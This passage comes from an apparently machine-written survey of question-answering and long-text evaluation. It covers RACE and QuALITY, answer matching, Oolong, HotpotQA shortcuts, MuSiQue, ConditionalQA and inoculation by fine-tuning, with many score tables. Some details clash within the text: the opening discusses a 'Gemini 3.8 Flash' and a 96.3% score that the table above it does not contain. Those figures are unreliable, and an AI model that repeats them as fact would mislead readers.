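| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.7 | 82.1 | 87.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6 | 79.5 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.7 | 74.5 | 80.8 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 | 63.7 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The best and worst models in the table are 7 points apart on the ordinary version of RACE, and pooling widens the gap to 29 points. The longer list of options is not itself the problem. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers from other groups of questions, every model did at least as well on QuALITY as it had with four options. The smaller models had evidently relied on ruling out options, while Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly recognised the right answer.

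Gemini's 96.3% is above Lai and colleagues' supposed ceiling of 94.5%, and far above the score expected if 18% of the questions have no unique answer. The model may be good at predicting which answer an examiner would choose, or its training data may have included these old exam questions. Many questions can also be answered without the passage. When it was removed, the models lost an average of 43% of their accuracy on RACE, but they were still right about half the time, twice as often as by guessing. The scores combine all types of question, so they are only indirect evidence about summaries. Even so, the best models of 2026 are very unlikely to have much trouble recognising a good summary among four options.

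Recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Eltahir and colleagues also deleted the right answers to two questions in each group of five from QuALITY and told the models that the list might not answer every question. Qwen3-32B still picked an option for 99% of the questions whose answer was missing, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 17%.

### Scoring written answers

Word-overlap scores work badly for answers of more than a few words. For example, if the reference answer is "Males are much larger than females", the correct answer "Females are smaller than males" has an F1 of only 73 and a ROUGE-L score of about 36. The false answer "Females are much larger than males" has a ROUGE-L score of 67 and an F1 of 100, because it uses exactly the same words as the reference.

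Using a language model as the grader avoids this, but what the grader is given matters a great deal. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on difficult mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check the written answers. They measured how well each method agreed with that program, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

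| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |

A small model given the reference answer was much better at grading answers than a model hundreds of times larger without it. Deciding whether two answers mean the same thing is usually easier than deciding whether an answer is right. In 85% of the cases where multiple-choice scoring disagreed with the program, multiple-choice scoring credited a model that couldn't produce the correct answer itself. On two sets of exam-style questions that people had graded, recent models given a reference answer agreed with the graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

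The method requires a question to be specific enough that only the reference answer, or a paraphrase of it, is correct (Chandak and colleagues), and many summary questions don't meet this condition. Suppose a model answers the sea-lion question with "They are fast swimmers", which the passage supports. A grader that compares this with the reference answer, "Males are much larger than females", will correctly find that they don't match, and the model will get no credit for a true answer. Better graders can therefore solve the problem of paraphrase, but they can't remove the ambiguity that comes from omitting the answer options.

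Chandak and colleagues suggest listing several correct answers for each question, which would help if a question has ten correct answers but not if it has hundreds. A grader could also check the answer against the passage. That would catch false statements, but a summary should also include the most important points, and people disagree about which those are.

### Gathering information across a long text

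Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) rate the summarisation tasks in HELMET, an earlier set of long-text tests, as realistic but hard to score. Their own test, *Oolong*, avoids this problem by asking questions that require reading a whole collection of texts but have a short answer. For example, a question might ask whether most of several hundred app reviews are positive. Each review is easy to classify, so the hard part is keeping track of all of them.

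The texts in the synthetic half of the test are lists of short items, such as reviews, headlines or text messages, each with a date and a user number. Some questions ask which category is most common, others are about particular users, and the hardest are about changes over time. A numerical answer gets partial credit of 0.75 to the power of the error, so an answer of 18 when the correct answer is 20 scores 0.75², or 56%.

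The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play *Dungeons & Dragons*. An episode averages 55,000 tokens. The questions are about the dice rolls and spells, which fans had counted by hand. To check whether models had memorised these statistics, Bertsch and colleagues asked three models 100 questions without the transcripts. Each model made three attempts, and the best attempt got six right.

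| Score | Lists, 8,000 tokens | Lists, 32,000 | Lists, 128,000 | One episode | Three episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

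Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, scored 29 points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, and GPT-5 scored 39 points lower. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in the table and probably do better.

Most of the decline comes from errors in finding and counting items, and little of it from misclassifying them. Bertsch and colleagues retested four models with the correct category printed beside every item, so the models only had to find the relevant items and count them. Scores rose by 1 to 11 points, and the gains were not consistently larger for longer lists.

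Some of the lowest scores are instead due to models not giving an answer. On lists of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of output tokens while still reasoning on 64% of questions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. DeepSeek R1 tended to label every item before deciding which ones mattered, and 56% of its attempts at the lists ended without an answer. GPT-5.2 often declined the task as impossible. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, whereas GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. Of all the questions at that length, GPT-5 answered about 37% correctly and GPT-5.2 about 17%. GPT-5.2 may have been more accurate on the questions it attempted only because it declined the hardest ones.

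GPT-5 scored lower when it searched the transcripts for relevant parts, the usual remedy for long texts, than when it read them in full. Bertsch and colleagues gave it a search tool and let it run code, with up to five steps per question. Its score fell by 16 points on one episode and by 18 points on two. Search works well when the answer is in one or two places, but these answers depend on dozens of details, and missing a few changes the total.

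Splitting the task is more promising for the lists. A program could have a model classify each item separately, then add up the results itself. Bertsch and colleagues accept that this would solve much of the synthetic half, but argue that ordinary users paste in a long document and ask their question. The transcripts are harder to divide, because the players may discuss one spell for many turns, return to it much later or decide afterwards that it never happened.

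## Questions with several conditions, and answers that hold only under conditions

Zhou and colleagues' system incorrectly answered the question about convenient transport and beautiful beaches, which states both conditions its answer must meet. A simpler example from HotpotQA is "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?" One paragraph lists three members of the baseball team, including Dave Parker, and another gives Parker's nickname.

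A conditional answer depends on conditions that are in the document and that the user may not know about. For example, Ann, who lives in the UK, asks whether she can get help with the cost of her husband's funeral. The government's page lists several requirements. She meets one, having been the partner of the person who died, but she doesn't say where the funeral will be. The correct answer is "yes" if she is arranging a funeral in the UK. The page also supports "no" if another close relative of her husband is in work.

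### How a span model can overlook a condition

Yang and colleagues explain that one way to answer the question about the Pirates is to list everyone who meets each condition, then pick the person who appears on every list. A span model has no such step, so a span that matches one condition very well can score higher than a span that meets both.

Splitting a long text into windows makes questions with several conditions even harder to answer. Suppose a question asks for a place with good trains and good beaches. One window of a travel guide praises Melbourne's trains, another praises its beaches, and a third contains a sentence about Thai beaches that closely resembles the question. If Melbourne scores 6 in each of its windows and Thailand scores 7 in the third, the system returns Thailand because it picks the highest single score, even though Melbourne's scores add up to 12.

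Within one window, BERT could learn to check both conditions, but if one condition is usually enough to find the answer in the training data, learning to check both does little to reduce its training error. In the example from HotpotQA, a model can find the answer by looking only for "The Cobra" and ignoring the Pirates, as long as no one else in the text has that nickname.

### Answering HotpotQA from one paragraph

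In a sample of 100 questions from HotpotQA's development and test sets, 15% required checking several properties. The share was 32% among the training questions that Yang and colleagues' own model answered correctly with high confidence, which they kept out of the development and test sets. For this 2018 neural model, questions with several conditions were therefore, if anything, easier than HotpotQA's other multi-hop questions.

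*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) offers a likely explanation. Their version of BERT reads each of a question's ten paragraphs separately, gives each one an answer and a score for "no answer here", and returns the answer from the paragraph where that score is lowest. This model can't combine facts from two paragraphs, yet it scored 67.1 F1 on the development questions. The best system on the public leaderboard at the time scored 69.8 on the test questions.

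People could also often answer questions without one of the two paragraphs the questions were written to require. On 200 questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs, while another group scored 82.1 without the paragraph that links the question to the answer. Prior knowledge of the missing fact may explain some of the second group's correct answers, but probably not most of them.

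Min and colleagues then examined 100 "bridge" questions, whose two paragraphs share a linking name, to see why one paragraph was so often enough.

| What the question requires | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 | The city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
| One paragraph, because the others offer no rival answer | 35 | The government position of the actress who played Corliss Archer |
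| One paragraph, because some conditions are redundant | 26 | The industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, who founded Kaiser Ventures |
| One paragraph, because it states everything | 8 | The release date of an album by Poison |
| Unclear, because the reference answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 | – |

Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a model can answer the question without using the film role. The question would be harder if the paragraphs included more actresses who had held one. Adding more text would not make the Kaiser Ventures question harder, because the company had only one founder. That question's other conditions describe him but don't help identify him.

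Min and colleagues also looked for better distracting paragraphs, choosing from 50 candidates for each question the eight that their model rated most likely to contain the answer. The model's score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but rose to 60.1 after retraining on questions with paragraphs chosen in the same way. The new paragraphs had mainly made the cues it relied on less reliable, and it could learn others that still required only one paragraph.

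The model did fail when a question clearly needed two facts. It scored 54.5, close to guessing between two names, on comparisons such as who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively. This suggests that a question's difficulty depends less on how many conditions it has than on whether a wrong candidate in the text meets some of them. The MRQA version of HotpotQA leaves out the irrelevant paragraphs, so it probably contains even fewer such candidates.

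### Scores by number of evidence sentences

HotpotQA's question writers marked the sentences needed for each answer, so one can also sort the questions by how many sentences they require. In *Answering while Summarizing*, Nishida and colleagues (2019) trained a model to select these sentences one at a time while also predicting the answer.

| Evidence sentences needed | Share of questions | Answer F1 | Evidence sentences found |
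|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.4% | 69.6 | 91.1% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 68.4 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 66.9 | 59.4% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 57.0 | 49.5% |

The model's answer score is less than 3 points lower on questions that need four sentences of evidence than on questions that need two, although it finds a much smaller share of the evidence. On the four-sentence questions, it selects exactly the right set of sentences 14% of the time but gets the answer exactly right 52.5% of the time. One explanation is that many questions don't need all their marked evidence. Another is that the part of the model that predicts the answer reads the whole text and can use sentences that the model doesn't select.

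The larger drop at five sentences is less certain than it looks, because that group has only 80 questions, as Nishida and colleagues acknowledge.

### MuSiQue: removing the shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the questions in *MuSiQue* to prevent models from answering them by skipping steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all k steps right with probability pᵏ. If it can answer the last step alone with probability r, skipping the earlier steps is more accurate whenever r is greater than pᵏ. With p = 0.8, working through two steps succeeds 64% of the time and working through four succeeds 41% of the time. A shortcut that works 60% of the time is therefore nearly as accurate as working through two steps and much more accurate than working through four.

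To make r small, Trivedi and colleagues joined single-step questions from existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and the answer to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" is Hifikepunye Pohamba. Before joining two questions, they hid the linking name in the second one, leaving "Who succeeded [blank]?", and gave the result to trained models with the correct paragraph and nine others. They discarded the question if the models could still find the answer, which left only 26.5% of the second questions. They also discarded first questions that models could answer without any paragraph.

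Crowd workers then turned each chain into one natural question, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The three steps are finding that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions with two to four steps. Each comes with 20 paragraphs, and the irrelevant ones come from paragraphs that answer other single-step questions, so a model can't recognise them by their style.

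The table compares MuSiQue with two earlier datasets, using 20,000 training questions from each. All scores are answer F1.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that reads the paragraphs but not the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that reads only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |

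The one-paragraph model scores 32 on MuSiQue, half its score on HotpotQA, while humans score only 6.5 points lower. MuSiQue doesn't remove shortcuts completely, since 32 is still well above zero. A separate test, which *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) also uses, splits the supporting paragraphs so that a model never sees them together. Under this test, a strong model could score an estimated 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue.

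Preventing overlap between the training and test questions lowered the one-paragraph model's score even more than the filter did. When Trivedi and colleagues divided the questions at random, as dataset builders usually do, many test questions shared a step, an answer or a paragraph with a training question, and the model scored 85.1. When they prevented this overlap but left out the filter, it scored 59.2.

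The best model on the development questions first breaks each question into steps, then answers them in order. It scored 57.9 F1 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. If one treats F1 as a probability, the two-step score implies about 0.76 per step, which predicts 44 for three steps and 34 for four. The actual scores are roughly in line with errors building up from one step to the next. A model that reads all 20 paragraphs at once scored about 42 whatever the number of steps. The formula predicts this pattern for a model that often skips to the last step.

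Giving the best model the correct breakdown of each question into steps raised its F1 by 9.4 points, from 49.8 to about 59, still far below the human score of 78.

A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs every question with a second set of paragraphs that lacks one of the necessary facts. A model gets credit only if it recognises which set is sufficient and answers correctly. On the test questions, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best multi-step model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The one-paragraph model's larger relative fall is good evidence that it was finding answers without checking the facts that led to them.

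### From four steps to dozens

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on all 2,417 answerable development questions in MuSiQue, 405 of which need four steps. But some ordinary questions need many more steps than that.

*MoNaCo* (2025) contains 1,315 questions that average 14.5 words, shorter than those in HotpotQA (17.5) or MuSiQue (15.7). Answering them all takes about 90,000 intermediate questions, or roughly 68 each, because many steps produce lists and a reader must check the next condition for every item. The lists average 16 items, with a median of five. The evidence is spread over dozens of documents and includes tables as well as paragraphs.

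A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 68 steps without a mistake only about half the time (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50). Not every mistake changes the final answer, so actual accuracy could be higher. Still, the calculation suggests why a model that does very well on HotpotQA may have trouble with a short question about a long list. The decline in Bertsch and colleagues' counting tests, even for Gemini 3 Pro, is consistent with this.

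### ConditionalQA

The questions so far each have one correct answer, however many conditions it must meet. *Conditional QA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021) presents a dataset in which the right answer may depend on facts the user hasn't given. It uses 652 pages about public policy from the UK government's website, on subjects such as visas, benefits and driving penalties. The pages average 1,358 tokens, and the longest has 9,230.

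Crowd workers in the UK saw only a page's table of contents and opening subsection, and each wrote a question and a scenario describing the asker's situation. Other workers, trained one to one, read the whole page, marked the evidence and listed every answer that could apply. If an answer depended on something missing from the scenario, they also marked the paragraph or list item that states the condition. In 325 further examples, workers took a question with a conditional answer and added one of its conditions to the scenario, so that a small change in the asker's situation could change the correct answer.

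Of the 3,427 questions, 1,751 have a yes/no answer, 1,527 have an answer taken from the text, and 149 have no answer. There are 803 questions with conditional answers. For example, a dog owner who asks about the fine for not cleaning up should get two answers: one amount if the fine is paid on the spot, and up to ten times as much if the case goes to court.

The scoring has to handle several answers in any order. If a model gives m answers and the reference has n, the scorer tries every way of matching them and keeps the best:

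EM = (number of exact matches / n) × γ

where γ is 1 if m is no greater than n, and e^(1 − m/n) if the model gives too many answers. If a model gives three answers where two are right, γ = e^(1 − 3/2) = e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61. The model therefore gets 61% credit if both correct answers are among its three. Giving only one of the two correct answers would earn 50%, so in this case an extra answer costs less than a missing one. With a single correct answer the penalty is harsher. A model that replies with both "yes" and "no" gets e^(−1), or about 37%.

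A second score also counts conditions, by multiplying the credit for each answer by the F1 of the conditions the model gives with it. This F1 is computed over whole paragraphs or list items. If an answer has two conditions and the model gives only one of them, precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so the model keeps 67% of the credit. It gets no credit if it gives neither condition, or if it adds a condition to an answer that has none.

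### Why the best models predicted no conditions

Sun and colleagues tested three fine-tuned models. ETC processes a page one section at a time. DocHopper searches first for the evidence, then the answer, then the conditions. FiD processes parts of the page separately, then uses all of them to generate its answers. The human readers answered 80 questions after seeing instructions and ten examples.

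| Exact match | Yes/no | Yes/no with conditions | Extractive | Extractive with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", no conditions | 62.2 | 42.8 | – | – |
| ETC | 63.1 | 47.5 | 8.9 | 6.9 |
| DocHopper | 64.9 | 49.1 | 17.8 | 15.5 |
| FiD | 64.2 | 48.0 | 25.2 | 22.5 |
| Human readers | 91.4 | 82.3 | 72.6 | 62.8 |

The best yes/no score, 64.9, is only 2.7 points higher than the score from always answering "yes". Sun and colleagues attribute FiD's lead on extractive questions to its ability to give several answers, which the other two models lacked. Combining evidence from different sections may also have contributed.

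All three models achieved their best overall scores with conditions when they never predicted a condition. About three-quarters of the answerable questions have no conditional answer, and for these any predicted condition is wrong. A model that can't reliably tell when a condition applies therefore scores higher by leaving conditions out than by guessing. The overall score obscures this failure, but on the questions that do have conditional answers, FiD's exact match was 45.2 for answers alone and 4.7 with conditions. Even that 4.7 comes from questions that also have an unconditional answer. Tuning DocHopper specifically for these questions raised its score with conditions only from 3.1 to 5.9.

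The human readers' scores also fell here, from 74.7 to 48.3. They did much better than the models, but a perfect score is probably unrealistic because readers with little training may disagree about which paragraph states a condition or whether the scenario already satisfies it.

Sun and colleagues also checked 200 of FiD's predictions by hand. The percentages are shares of the errors they found.

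| Type of error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the correct answers | 24.5% | "a microchip", without "rabies vaccination" |
| Wrong extract of the right type | 20.3% | "3" penalty points when the answer is 6 |
| Wrong choice between yes and no | 19.5% | "no" when the answer is "yes" |
| Right answer, wrong conditions | 14.4% | "yes", without the limit on a company's balance sheet |
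| Wrong extract of the wrong type | 9.3% | The name of the tax office when the answer is an account number |
| An answer when the page has none | 7.6% | "yes" to a question about a tax reduction |
| Yes/no confused with extractive | 4.2% | "no" to a question beginning with "how" |

In the first and fourth rows, which make up 39% of the errors, FiD's answer was correct but incomplete. Such an answer could still badly mislead someone applying for a benefit. For example, a person who is told "yes" without the balance-sheet limit has no reason to check whether their company is below it.

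### Checking conditions one at a time

*Chain of Condition* (Lin, Lai and Feng, 2024) has a language model deal with conditions more explicitly. The model first finds all the conditions in the document and groups them by "and" or "or". It then checks each one against the user's scenario and labels it satisfied, contradicted or not mentioned. An ordinary program works out which unmentioned conditions matter, and the model uses the labels to write the answer.

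Suppose a childbirth benefit requires the applicant's partner to be the child's biological father or to have lived with the applicant for three years. If he is the father in the scenario, the program drops the other condition, because one satisfied condition is enough to satisfy an "or" group. Similarly, one contradicted condition is enough to make an "and" group fail. The program reports an unmentioned condition only if the other conditions in its group don't already determine whether the group is satisfied.

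Lin and colleagues tested the method on ConditionalQA's development questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning.

| System | EM | EM with conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TReasoner, fine-tuned | 57.2 | 46.1 |
| LSD with Longformer, fine-tuned | 58.7 | 45.0 |
| GPT-3.5, sections found by search | 56.6 | 42.1 |
| GPT-3.5, long-text version | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-3.5, hand-picked sections | 64.6 | 52.9 |
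| GPT-4, hand-picked sections | 70.8 | 56.9 |

The last two rows overstate the advantage over fine-tuning, because the models in those rows received only sections in which annotators had marked evidence. The long-text version of GPT-3.5, which didn't have this help, still beat the fine-tuned models, but by only 2.4 points with conditions. When a search program chose the sections, GPT-3.5 scored lower than both fine-tuned models.

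Most of the benefit comes from having a separate program handle the logic. When Lin and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this step instead, the score with conditions fell from 52.9 to 36.7, while the score for answers alone didn't change. GPT-3.5 could often read individual conditions but was bad at working out which ones still mattered.

GPT-3.5 with Lin and colleagues' method was much less accurate at identifying conditions when there were several. Its F1 for the conditions alone was 84.5 on questions with at most one condition and 31.6 on questions with three or more. The first score is high partly because many questions in that group have no conditions, and a model gets full credit for listing none. A rival method that turns the document into computer code scored 87.9 on the first group but only 4.0 on the second, probably because it very rarely listed conditions. On conditional answers alone,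 Lin and colleagues' method scored 56.0 EM for the answer and 18.9 for the answer and conditions together, so GPT-3.5 still usually failed to give a complete response.

### Conditions that the user takes for granted

In ConditionalQA, a user leaves out facts about their own situation. A question can also be incomplete because the user assumes one meaning and doesn't notice another. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example "Who was the king of England in 1688?" in *CondAmbigQA*. The answer is James II before the Glorious Revolution in December and William III after it. They expect a model to give both answers, with the period for each as its condition.

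The dataset has 200 ambiguous questions, each with 20 excerpts from Wikipedia. GPT-4o drafted the conditions and answers, and people corrected them. A smaller language model then scored the tested models' answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the corrected versions.

| Answer score | No conditions | Model finds conditions first | Correct conditions given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
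| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GLM4 (9 billion) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Looking for the conditions before answering roughly doubles the score. Part of the gain may come from the format, because the reference answers are organised by condition and an ordinary answer may cover only one condition. Correct conditions can also nearly reveal the answer. Even when given them, these small models scored below 0.4, so finding the conditions was not their only difficulty.

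Li and colleagues found that larger models, including GPT-4o, identified conditions better than smaller ones, with scores that peaked at about 0.45 to 0.50 compared with 0.35 to 0.40. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it also helped write the references.

### ConditionalQA in 2026

*KGCaRe*, published in August 2026, describes a method meant to help a model find conditions scattered across a document. A language model first turns the document into short facts, such as "applicant – must submit – form", and stores them as a network. To answer a question, it follows links from the people and things in the question, discards irrelevant facts and decides whether it has enough information. If not, it suggests further terms to look for. It then answers using both these facts and passages from an ordinary search.

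With GPT-4o, the method scored 67.6 F1 on ConditionalQA's development questions, compared with 62.3 for ordinary search and 59.2 for a plain prompt containing the document's text. On conditional answers, it scored 48.9, below the 52.0 of an earlier method that also combines a network of facts with search. Oddly, the much weaker Mistral model scored 57.2 on these answers with the same method. The category is small enough that chance could account for much of this variation.

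The results look clearest on yes/no questions. GPT-4o scored 83.1 with the new method on all 136 of them, and 88.7 after the researchers set aside 30 questions with several valid answers. Those 30 include the cases ConditionalQA was designed to test, in which the answer is "yes" under one condition and "no" under another. On the remaining 106 questions, GPT-4o scored 85.8 with the plain text prompt, which is three fewer correct answers than with the new method. It got 71.7% of the 106 right without seeing any document, through some mixture of guessing and what it already knew about British policy.

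All four models compared are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest, GPT-4o, came out in 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the best current models handle conditional answers.

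## Testing whether missing training questions cause the errors

Zhou and colleagues found very few questions like "What do we know about X?" in their in-domain training data and attributed their system's failure on such questions to this shortage. Another possible explanation is that the system could not have learned to answer them from any number of examples. Collecting more questions would help only if the shortage contributed to the failure. Both explanations could be partly right. For example, a span model trained on a thousand such questions might learn to pick a sensible sentence but still be unable to combine two sentences.

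### What a proper test requires

1. Define the question type precisely enough that two people, or a program, would pick out the same questions.
2. Count these questions in the training data and in the test data.
3. Compare the model's error rate on them with its error rate on other questions.
4. Add training examples of this type. In a separate run, add the same number of new examples of other types.
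5. Retest both versions on new questions of this type, about passages that neither version has seen.

The separate run in step 4 is needed because any new examples from a target dataset also teach a model about that dataset's texts and the usual length of its answers. Zhou and colleagues raised F1 by 2.5 points by adding 381 examples, but these were of mixed types, and the comparison was with adding no examples. Only 127 came from RACE. Just over a tenth of the questions in RACE's high-school exams are about a passage's theme. If the share was similar among the 127, about a dozen of them asked about a passage as a whole.

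Miller and colleagues' reweighting explained almost none of the performance drop on Reddit and Amazon. It covered the first three steps, but only for broad categories that did not include summary questions.

### Checking an explanation on every question

Wu and colleagues built the tool Errudite to make the first three steps routine. A researcher writes the suspected cause of an error as a precise query, such as "questions longer than 20 tokens" rather than "long questions". The tool then finds every matching question, including those the model got right.

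Their main example is the idea that BiDAF recognises what type of answer a question needs but picks the wrong item of that type. Asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it named John Debney, who arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten model builders in their study had proposed this explanation themselves. The query adds one condition at a time:

| Questions included | Exactly right |
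|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| The answer is a name, date or similar item | 80% |
| The passage also has other items of that type | 79% |
| BiDAF's own answer is also of that type | 88% |

Other items of the same type therefore hardly lower accuracy. Replacing the wrongly chosen item with a symbol corrected only about half of BiDAF's errors of this kind. In 29% of cases the model chose a different wrong answer, almost always another item of the same type, and in 23% it still selected the same place in the text, including the symbol. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) applies the same method to relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things named in a text are related. It checks that a whole group of examples has an above-average error rate before rewriting any of them.

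A query that finds questions like "What do we know about X?" would be easy to write. Questions with several conditions are harder to find automatically, because "and" can join two conditions, as in "convenient transport and beautiful beaches", or just be part of a name, as in "Romeo and Juliet". Rewriting these questions to ask about one condition at a time could still work well. If a system answers "Melbourne" when asked about transport alone and about beaches alone, but not when asked about both, it has trouble combining the conditions.

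### Inoculation by fine-tuning

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a method for the last two steps. It starts with a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a "challenge" set built to expose a weakness. The researcher fine-tunes the model briefly on a few challenge examples, then tests it again on both sets.

If the model now does well on both sets, the original training data probably lacked variety, and a little exposure was enough to fix that. If neither score changes, the problem is probably in the model itself. If the model gets worse on the original set, that suggests that doing well on the two sets requires conflicting habits.

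Liu and colleagues tried up to 1,000 examples from each of six challenge sets. Five are for natural language inference, and the sixth is Jia and Liang's set of SQuAD passages with distracting sentences.

| Challenge | Gap between original and challenge scores | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stays high |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stays high |
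| Spelling errors | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Mostly remains | Unchanged |
| Reasoning with numbers | Closed with 100 examples | Falls substantially |
| Distracting sentences in SQuAD | Over 60% closed with 400 examples | Falls by 7% |

The first five rows are for the ESIM model and the last is for BiDAF. A second model for each task showed similar trends.

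A hundred examples are less than 0.03% of the original training data, so the first two results are good evidence that ESIM could handle the added phrases and had failed only because its training data lacked them. The result for numbers shows how the method can mislead, because a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three rules about where the words "more than" and "less than" appear are enough to label 82% of the set correctly. For example, when either phrase is in the hypothesis, the right label is nearly always "neutral". ESIM probably learned rules like these instead of arithmetic, and they do not hold in the original data.

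BiDAF's improvement on distracting sentences has a similar explanation. The added sentence always came last, and Jia and Liang had already found that retraining taught BiDAF to ignore the end of the passage. When retraining closes a gap, then, the model has learned something that works on the challenge set, but it may not be the skill the set was meant to test. The same could happen with summary questions if, for instance, most of the added examples had their answers in the opening sentence.

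If the gap remains, the result is also inconclusive, because 1,000 examples may be too few. BERT's large gain on WikiHop came after training on up to 15,000 of that dataset's examples, and nobody knows whether 1,000 would have been enough.

Later work mostly found the same trade-off between the two test sets. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports that using 100 to 300 altered examples to inoculate RoBERTa models that reason about tables raised their scores on the altered test sets but lowered them on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) notes that most analysis of inoculation concerned natural language inference, with little on question answering.

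### Inoculation in the MRQA competition

Fisch and colleagues applied the idea to whole datasets. They fine-tuned their larger BERT baseline separately on the development questions of each of six target datasets, then tested it on other questions from the same dataset. They wanted to know whether this extra training would let the baseline catch up with D-Net, the competition's winner, which had not trained on those development questions.

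| Target dataset | Examples added | Baseline F1 before | D-Net F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction | 2,948 | 84.7 | 89.0 | 4.3 |
| BioASQ | 1,504 | 66.6 | 75.3 | 8.7 |
| DuoRC | 1,501 | 55.1 | 66.6 | 11.5 |
| RACE | 674 | 41.4 | 53.5 | 12.1 |
| TextbookQA | 1,503 | 53.2 | 67.6 | 14.4 |
| DROP | 1,503 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 18.0 |

The baseline gained 4.6 points overall, about 40% of the average gap. It improved relative to D-Net on every dataset but caught up only on RelationExtraction. Fisch and colleagues suggest that added examples help a lot on this dataset because it covers a limited number of relations, such as where someone was educated. RelationExtraction also had the smallest initial gap and about twice as many added examples as any other dataset.

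D-Net's general strength could fully account for the five remaining gaps. D-Net uses stronger pre-trained models than the baseline and leads it by 7.8 points on the six training datasets, where both had plenty of examples. After fine-tuning, the average gap on the target datasets was 6.9 points. Fisch and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, that D-Net is the stronger model overall. Liu and colleagues' reasoning would attribute the gaps to a weakness in the baseline rather than in its training data, but they compared one model's results on two test sets, while Fisch and colleagues compared two different models.

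Fine-tuning D-Net on the same examples would have been more informative. If D-Net had gained as much as BERT, that would have shown that its earlier training also left gaps that a few examples could fill. Giving BERT far more target examples would also help, since 674 exam questions may be too few to teach anything difficult.

Even then, the experiment would test whether the training data covered each dataset, not whether it covered each question type. RACE is the only one of the six datasets with many questions about a passage as a whole, and the conversion to spans removed many of them. Probably fewer than 70 of its 674 examples were questions of this kind.

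### Similar text or similar reasoning

The 2019 transfer table is another way to examine coverage, because its source datasets resemble the targets in different ways. ComplexWebQuestions requires multi-hop reasoning, like HotpotQA, and uses web snippets, like SearchQA and one version of TriviaQA. DROP uses text from Wikipedia, like SQuAD and HotpotQA, but differs from them in its questions about quantities.

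Talmor and Berant report the exact-match scores below for the smaller BERT. The last two columns show the scores after further training on up to 15,000 examples from the target dataset.

| First trained on | ComplexWebQuestions | DROP | ComplexWebQuestions, after | DROP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 12.0 | 5.5 | 29.0 | 18.6 |
| NewsQA | 12.4 | 4.4 | 29.4 | 17.8 |
| SearchQA | 18.5 | 2.8 | 30.0 | 17.6 |
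| TriviaQA, snippets | 19.7 | 3.6 | 30.6 | 17.6 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia pages | 16.5 | 5.1 | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| HotpotQA | 15.5 | 9.1 | 30.2 | 17.2 |
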